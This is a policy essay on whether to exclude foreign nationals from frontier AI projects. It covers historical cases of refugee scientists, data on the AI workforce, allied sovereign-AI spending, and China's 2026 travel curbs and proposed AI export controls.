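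Nobody has measured how much capability leaks by each route. Insiders still matter because they can reveal things that a model's answers don't, such as failed experiments and plans. But other routes, such as distillation, limit the benefit of a ban. If a rival can get half of a secret's value that way, excluding every disloyal employee protects at most the other half.

### Relatives whom a rival state can pressure

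The best argument for exclusion is that a ban removes people whose relatives a rival state can threaten, even if those people are honest now. This argument doesn't depend on past spying cases.

Governments do put pressure on people abroad through their relatives. In 2017 people working for the Chinese government flew an elderly man from China to New Jersey so that he would urge his son, a former official, to return home. A federal jury convicted three people over the campaign in 2023. The campaign was meant to bring back a fugitive, but a government could use the same method to make someone hand over a file.

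None of the convicted people in the table is known to have acted because of a threat to relatives. Fuchs and Nunn May believed in communism, Williams wanted money, and Ding was building a business. This is only weak evidence against the argument, because people under threat have good reason to stay silent, and a ban may already keep them away from the most sensitive work.

The best reply is that citizenship is a poor guide to whose relatives a foreign government can reach. Koval was American by birth, but his parents and wife lived in the Soviet Union while he worked at the bomb plants. If a Chinese engineer with parents in China became an American citizen, a ban on Chinese citizens would no longer cover her, even though her parents still lived there. The ban would still exclude a Chinese colleague whose whole family had moved to California.

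Requiring two people to approve access to the weights makes such threats less useful for stealing the weights, but an engineer under pressure could still describe a training method from memory. Keeping her off the project would be more effective against that risk than any limit on copying.

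## What exclusion costs in talent, allies and rival programmes

A developer that keeps an engineer off a sensitive project avoids the risk that she will leak it, but loses her work. Restrictions can also push allies to build their own technology, and can strengthen a rival or encourage it to close itself off. These harms are harder to count than thefts, because there is no record of the discoveries that people would have made without the restrictions.

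Researchers have the best data on talent, since they can count foreign scientists and follow where they go, but these figures rarely show how much work a restriction prevented. Allied governments publish what they plan to spend on their own AI, but it's hard to tell which plans the American orders caused. The effect on rivals is the least well measured, because China had its own reasons for much of what it did in 2026.

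### Refugee scientists and the bomb

In 1940 the British government kept Otto Frisch, an Austrian refugee, out of its secret work on radar because he was legally an enemy alien, a citizen of a country at war with Britain. That left him free to think about uranium with Rudolf Peierls. Their calculation persuaded the government to study a bomb, but the government's committee at first excluded both men from its discussions of their idea.

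American officials were also wary. In 1940 US Army intelligence advised against employing Enrico Fermi or Leo Szilard on secret work. Fermi had left Italy in 1938, when new racial laws threatened his Jewish wife. He became an enemy alien when Italy and the United States went to war in December 1941, and he then needed permission to travel from New York to Chicago, where he was going to build the first nuclear reactor. The government lifted the restrictions on Italians in October 1942, less than two months before the reactor started up.

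Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, came from Germany but became an American citizen in 1941. A strict ban on foreign nationals would have admitted him but excluded Fermi.

Szilard, a Hungarian, had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and helped Albert Einstein write the 1939 letter that warned Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. He also insisted that suppliers make purer graphite for the reactor, because traces of boron would absorb the neutrons that keep a reaction going. German physicists tested impure graphite, concluded that graphite wouldn't work and turned to heavy water, which was scarce.

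General Groves found Szilard disruptive and distrusted him. In October 1942 Groves drafted a letter for the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, to sign, asking the Attorney General to intern Szilard until the war ended. Stimson refused (see William Lanouette's biography of Szilard, *Genius in the Shadows*, 1992). Groves then had agents follow Szilard, who became an American citizen in 1943, but they found no sign of disloyalty.

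By the time Groves wrote his letter, Szilard had made most of his important contributions, so interning him would have hurt the project much less than turning him away in 1939. The same willingness to employ refugees let in Klaus Fuchs. Nobody can measure exactly how what Fuchs gave away compares with what Fermi and the others built, but a rule strict enough to exclude all refugees would probably have delayed the American bomb by more than Fuchs's spying sped up the Soviet one.

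*German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* (2014), by Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Fabian Waldinger, examines the effect of chemists who fled to the United States after 1933. American patenting rose by about 31 per cent in the émigrés' fields compared with the fields of other German chemists. Much of the increase came from Americans who were new to those fields. If AI research works similarly, excluding a good researcher also means losing some of the work that colleagues would have done.

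### Qian Xuesen

Qian Xuesen came to the United States from China in 1935 and became one of its leading rocket scientists. He helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, advised the US Army Air Forces during the Second World War and questioned captured German rocket engineers in 1945. He did this work with a security clearance while still a Chinese citizen, and in 1949 he applied for American citizenship.

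In June 1950 the army withdrew Qian's security clearance. The FBI believed he had belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s, which he denied. Qian decided to go back to China, but officials seized his papers, locked him up for about two weeks and then confined him to the Los Angeles area for five years. They hoped his knowledge would become outdated. In 1955 the US government let him leave while it was negotiating with China over Americans held there.

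The next year Qian gave the Chinese government a plan for an aviation and missile industry and took charge of its new missile research academy. In October 1966 China launched a nuclear warhead on a missile developed through this work. Dan Kimball, a senior Navy official who had tried to keep Qian in the United States, later called his treatment "the stupidest thing this country ever did".

Historians disagree about how much difference Qian made. The Soviet Union gave China missiles, drawings and advisers until 1960, and the first missile China built was a copy of a Soviet one. China also had other scientists who had trained abroad. Iris Chang's biography, *Thread of the Silkworm* (1995), presents Qian mainly as an organiser and teacher who had the trust of China's leaders, and less as the designer of particular missiles. She found no proof that he had spied for China. Estimates that he saved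 the programme many years depend on the assumption that nobody else could have done the job.

Withdrawing his clearance stopped him from learning newer secrets, and the five-year wait made his knowledge less current, but he still had what he had learned in 15 years. The United States lost his work during the wait and then lost him to a rival. A similar risk arises when an AI developer shuts out an engineer who already understands its training methods. She may join a competitor abroad, and an American employer has no power to keep her in the country.

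Qian's case is also extreme, which is why people remember it. Most scientists who lose a clearance don't go on to run a foreign missile programme, so his case shows how much a country can lose by excluding a scientist, but not how often such losses occur.

### How many AI researchers are foreign

AI developers don't normally publish their staff's citizenship, so researchers look at conference papers. The *Global AI Talent Tracker* (2024), by the American research group MacroPolo, uses papers from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Among top researchers who worked at American institutions in 2022, 37 per cent had taken their first degree in the United States and 38 per cent in China, up from 31 and 27 per cent in 2019.

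Graylin and Rosenwasser cite MacroPolo when they say that more than two-thirds of top researchers in the United States trained abroad. This matches the 2019 data, but the newer figure is 63 per cent. They also say that up to 70 per cent of staff at leading developers are foreign-born, but don't describe the sample behind that figure. MacroPolo's figures are based on conference papers and may not describe developers' staff well, because academics write many of those papers and developers keep much of their research private.

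In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment, a research organisation in Washington, studied 100 leading AI researchers from China who had worked at American institutions in 2019, and found that 87 still did. The study predates the June 2026 order, so it can't show whether the order drove anyone away. It also leaves out younger researchers who might have come after 2019 but didn't.

China increasingly trains its own AI researchers. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent* (2025), Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution examined about 200 researchers who wrote DeepSeek's papers. More than half had never studied or worked outside China, and only about a quarter had spent time at an American institution. Whether American laboratories excluded or welcomed Chinese citizens would have made no difference to most of this team.

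Restrictions can discourage people whom they don't formally cover. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities for *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), after the Justice Department's China Initiative had led to several failed prosecutions of academics. About 61 per cent had felt pressure to leave the country. People who feel that pressure may not leave, but the study also found that departures had risen after the programme began. The pandemic and better jobs in China probably account for some of that rise.

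Companies may also respond by hiring in other countries. The economist Britta Glennon found that when the United States limited skilled-work visas, multinational companies expanded their foreign offices, particularly in Canada, India and China. A developer can get round a visa limit this way, but not an order like the one of June 2026, which applied to foreign nationals anywhere in the world.

None of these figures measures the share of staff whom an export rule would exclude. Suppose 700 of a developer's 1,000 engineers were born abroad, and of those, 300 have become citizens and 200 have green cards. Only the remaining 200 are foreign persons, so the rule would exclude 20 per cent of the engineers rather than 70 per cent. That would still be a serious loss, and the exclusion might fall heavily on recent graduates with the newest skills.

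Press coverage of the June order often missed this difference. Financial Express, an Indian newspaper, listed prominent Anthropic staff who might lose access, starting with executives of Indian origin. It listed nationalities for most of the others without establishing whether they also had American citizenship or a green card. It described one researcher as having EB-1 status, a category of green card, so he may not have been a foreign person.

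Measuring the harm properly would require developers' records of resignations, refused job offers and delayed projects, broken down by immigration status, for several months before and after the order. Even those records might show little effect, because the order lasted only 18 days.

### What allies did after the June order

Businesses responded fastest. SC Media UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders* quotes British advisers who said companies should now treat an AI model as an outside dependency, as they already do with a cloud provider, and plan for losing it. A company can do this fairly cheaply by testing its software with a second model, but it gains little if that model is also American and Washington restricts both.

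Developers outside the United States used the order in their advertising. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Sakana, a Japanese AI company, offered its Fugu Ultra model as "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Two days after the order, Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Like Z.ai's GLM-5.2, both models were almost certainly in development before the order. Their launches show that developers expected customers to worry about access, but they don't show how many customers switched.

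The larger public programmes are older still, and their headline figures are promises or targets.

| Place | Plan | First announced | What the figure means |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | IndiaAI Mission, for computing power and Indian models | March 2024 | About $1.25 billion approved over five years |
| Canada | Computing power for Canadian researchers and companies | April 2024 | C$2 billion promised over five years |
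| European Union | InvestAI, including very large AI data centres | February 2025 | €200 billion target, mostly private money |
| Britain | Sovereign AI Unit, to support British AI companies | 2025 | Up to £500 million promised |
| Japan | Support for Japanese models | December 2025 | About ¥1 trillion planned over five years, according to Japanese newspapers |

None of these plans can have been a response to the June order, or to the White House's request in September to test models before Britain did. The two events may have made ministers keener to carry out the plans, which would show up as larger budgets or faster spending in 2027. Until then, it would be wrong to count the full sums as a cost of American restrictions. Governments also want these plans to bring local jobs, models that work well in their own languages, and control over public data.

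Britain's immediate response was to ask for access to American models. Keir Starmer sought an exemption in June, and Kanishka Narayan lobbied for UK AISI's access in the autumn. The requests suggest that ministers saw no equally good replacement, at least in the short run.

Chinese models are the easiest substitute for many users. Singapore built its national model on Qwen, and the United Arab Emirates built K2-Think on it, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. They also report that Chinese open models had less than 2 per cent of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects programmers to many models, in late 2024. By 2026 they had about 61 per cent of traffic among its top models. Most of that growth probably had nothing to do with the June order, since the models were cheap and improving quickly. OpenRouter's customers can also switch models more easily than a bank with a long contract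 can.

American restrictions may therefore reduce the United States' influence without making its allies independent. Shivam (2026) points out in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that Indian firms that build on models from DeepSeek or Alibaba could also lose access to future versions under rules that Beijing proposed in October.

### Why a national model is unlike a national bomb

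Britain and France both built nuclear weapons without American designs. Britain decided to build its own in 1947, and France developed its weapons while American policy opposed its programme. Because Britain was excluded, it had to duplicate American research, and it became an ally that depended less on the United States.

An ally that loses access to an AI model has better alternatives than Britain had with nuclear weapons. It can rent another company's model the same day or download an open one that is only months behind. Britain had no company to turn to as a second supplier. Its nearest equivalent to renting was Project E, an arrangement of the late 1950s under which British bombers carried American bombs that stayed in American custody.

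A national model also loses its value much sooner than a nuclear weapon. A bomb that Britain designed in the 1950s could still destroy a city ten years later, but a government that pays for a frontier model in 2026 may find a better one available for free in 2027. The government has to keep paying for chips and staff to stay close to the frontier. Full independence is therefore harder for an ally than the nuclear comparison suggests, and a brief American restriction is less likely to create a permanent competitor.

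The comparison still holds for bargaining. Like Britain in 1958, an ally with a good AI developer of its own would have something to trade, even if its best model were half a year behind.

### China's own limits on people and models

Since early 2026, China has restricted foreign travel by leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reports that by September officials had begun requiring the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives to get approval before going abroad, even for short trips. Its unnamed sources didn't know whether the rule covered the families of everyone already restricted.

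Separate rules on exit bans took effect on 15 September. They let China stop its citizens from leaving if it considers them a danger to the country's "industrial or technological security", according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). China is mostly trying to stop its own experts from taking secrets abroad, whereas the United States keeps secrets from foreigners who want to come in. China too may lose talent, since an ambitious student who expects to be barred from travelling has a reason to leave early in her career.

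On 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of controlled exports. MOFCOM's notice, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), lists 23 of them under AI. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) explains that China would ban some exports, such as AI systems that write and disguise malicious code well enough to attack critical infrastructure. Others, including tools that help people find software flaws, would need a licence.

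The core technology of a large model, including its weights and source code, would also need a licence. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) says a model would be covered if it met any one of these conditions:

- Its developer used at least 10²⁶ operations to train it.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters, the individual numbers in its weights.
- It ranks in the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, safety or use.

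ChinaTalk counted no Chinese models that had reached the first threshold by 20 October, and the largest had used about a fifth of that computing power. Four had passed the second threshold. The third is vague because the draft names no ranking body and rankings disagree. Reports differ on whether the model must have been trained on "important data", a Chinese legal category for information that could harm national security or the economy if it leaked. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) treats this as an additional condition, while Shivam lists it as a separate ground for control.

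Under the Chinese draft, foreigners could still use even the restricted models through apps, websites and online connections. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the proposal covers putting a restricted model on computers abroad but excludes access through an API, the connection that lets one program use another. The June order to Anthropic did almost the reverse, cutting off remote users who never received a copy. The draft is closer to the abandoned American control on model weights of January 2025, which had the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

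The draft may not end the release of open models. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and the ministry says developers who want to publish more could get automatic licences. The ministry also promised easier exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body China proposed in 2025, in a statement reprinted by the Chinese technology news site IT Home. If Beijing keeps that promise, it will have its own form of sharing technology with allies first.

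Companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since the day of the announcement. The public comment period ended on 15 November, but the licence rules and bans were still only proposals on 3 December, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026).

Some Chinese developers had already changed what they release. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, report that Alibaba withheld the weights of its newest flagship Qwen model, and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced their new models' ability to attack computers. Two likely reasons are the draft export ban and researchers' recent discovery that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. Alibaba may also want customers to pay for its best model.

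### Is China answering Washington?

The June order cannot have caused China's first restrictions, because the travel limits began months earlier. In April the state planning agency ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI company founded in China that had moved to Singapore. In May a group of Chinese legal experts proposed keeping the most sensitive models inside the country, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026).

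The same Reuters story gives better evidence of American influence on what followed. China's commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in the month before 8 July to discuss limits on foreign access to their best models. Two sources said officials were deeply worried that Washington might use Mythos against China. That worry is about the model itself, so officials might have had it even if every foreigner could still use Mythos.

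Beijing has reacted directly to American pressure before. In 2020 it added algorithms to the same export list after Trump threatened to ban TikTok unless an American company bought the app's US business. The new rules would similarly target the Manus sale, because companies now have to register any change that puts Chinese technology under foreign control.

Chinese officials deny that they are retaliating. *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, calls the revision routine and says it isn't directed at any country. A government would probably say this even if it were retaliating, but part of the claim is plausible. China has revised the list several times since 2001, and the October additions also covered gene therapy and solar panels, which have little to do with Mythos.

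China wants to depend less on the United States even when Washington relaxes its rules. After the American government approved limited sales of Nvidia's H200 chips, Beijing discouraged Chinese developers from buying them, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. It wanted them to use Chinese chips, even though these were worse.

China would most likely have protected its AI in some form once it had models worth protecting, and American actions probably affected the timing and the details. The dispute over Manus probably mattered more than the order to Anthropic. If so, only a small part of China's restrictions resulted from excluding foreigners from American models, and an American promise to admit them again wouldn't remove most of the rest.

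### When a short delay may be worth the price

Supporters of exclusion can accept all these drawbacks and still argue that delaying a rival by a few months is worth them. Suppose a new model finds serious flaws in hospital and bank software, the owners need three months to repair them, and a rival will have a similar model in two. A restriction that delays the rival by one month would give the owners time to finish. That month would matter much less if the rival were already a year behind, so a short lead can strengthen the case for exclusion.

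This argument depends on using the time for something specific, such as those repairs. Any delay at home also reduces the time gained. If excluding foreign engineers slows the rival by four weeks but makes the American developer's next model six weeks late, the lead shrinks by two weeks. Cutting off foreign customers doesn't have that drawback, though the developer loses income it could have spent on research.

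Supporters can also point out that allies complain about restrictions but stay. Britain resented being cut off in 1946, but it resumed nuclear cooperation with the United States in 1958 and later bought American missiles for its submarines. Nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration five months after the June order. France, however, left NATO's military command in 1966, though American nuclear policy was only one of its grievances. An ally is most likely to stay if the alternatives are poor, and China would make them poorer by keeping its best model weights within the country.

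Contracts would be better evidence than speeches of whether the restrictions drive away allied customers. If British and Japanese companies renew their deals with American developers in 2027 about as often as American companies do, the restrictions have probably done little damage. If they renew much less often, and say in tenders that they want a supplier whose service Washington can't cut off, the damage is real. Officials would also have to compare prices, because a customer may leave for a cheaper model and blame the restrictions.

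Testers could judge the delay by measuring how long Chinese developers take to match each new American model on the same private tests, and comparing models that foreigners could use freely with models that Washington restricted from the start. If Chinese developers match both kinds equally fast, excluding foreigners hasn't delayed them. If they take noticeably longer to match the restricted models, policymakers can weigh the months gained against the engineers and customers lost, although differences in computing power would make even that comparison uncertain.
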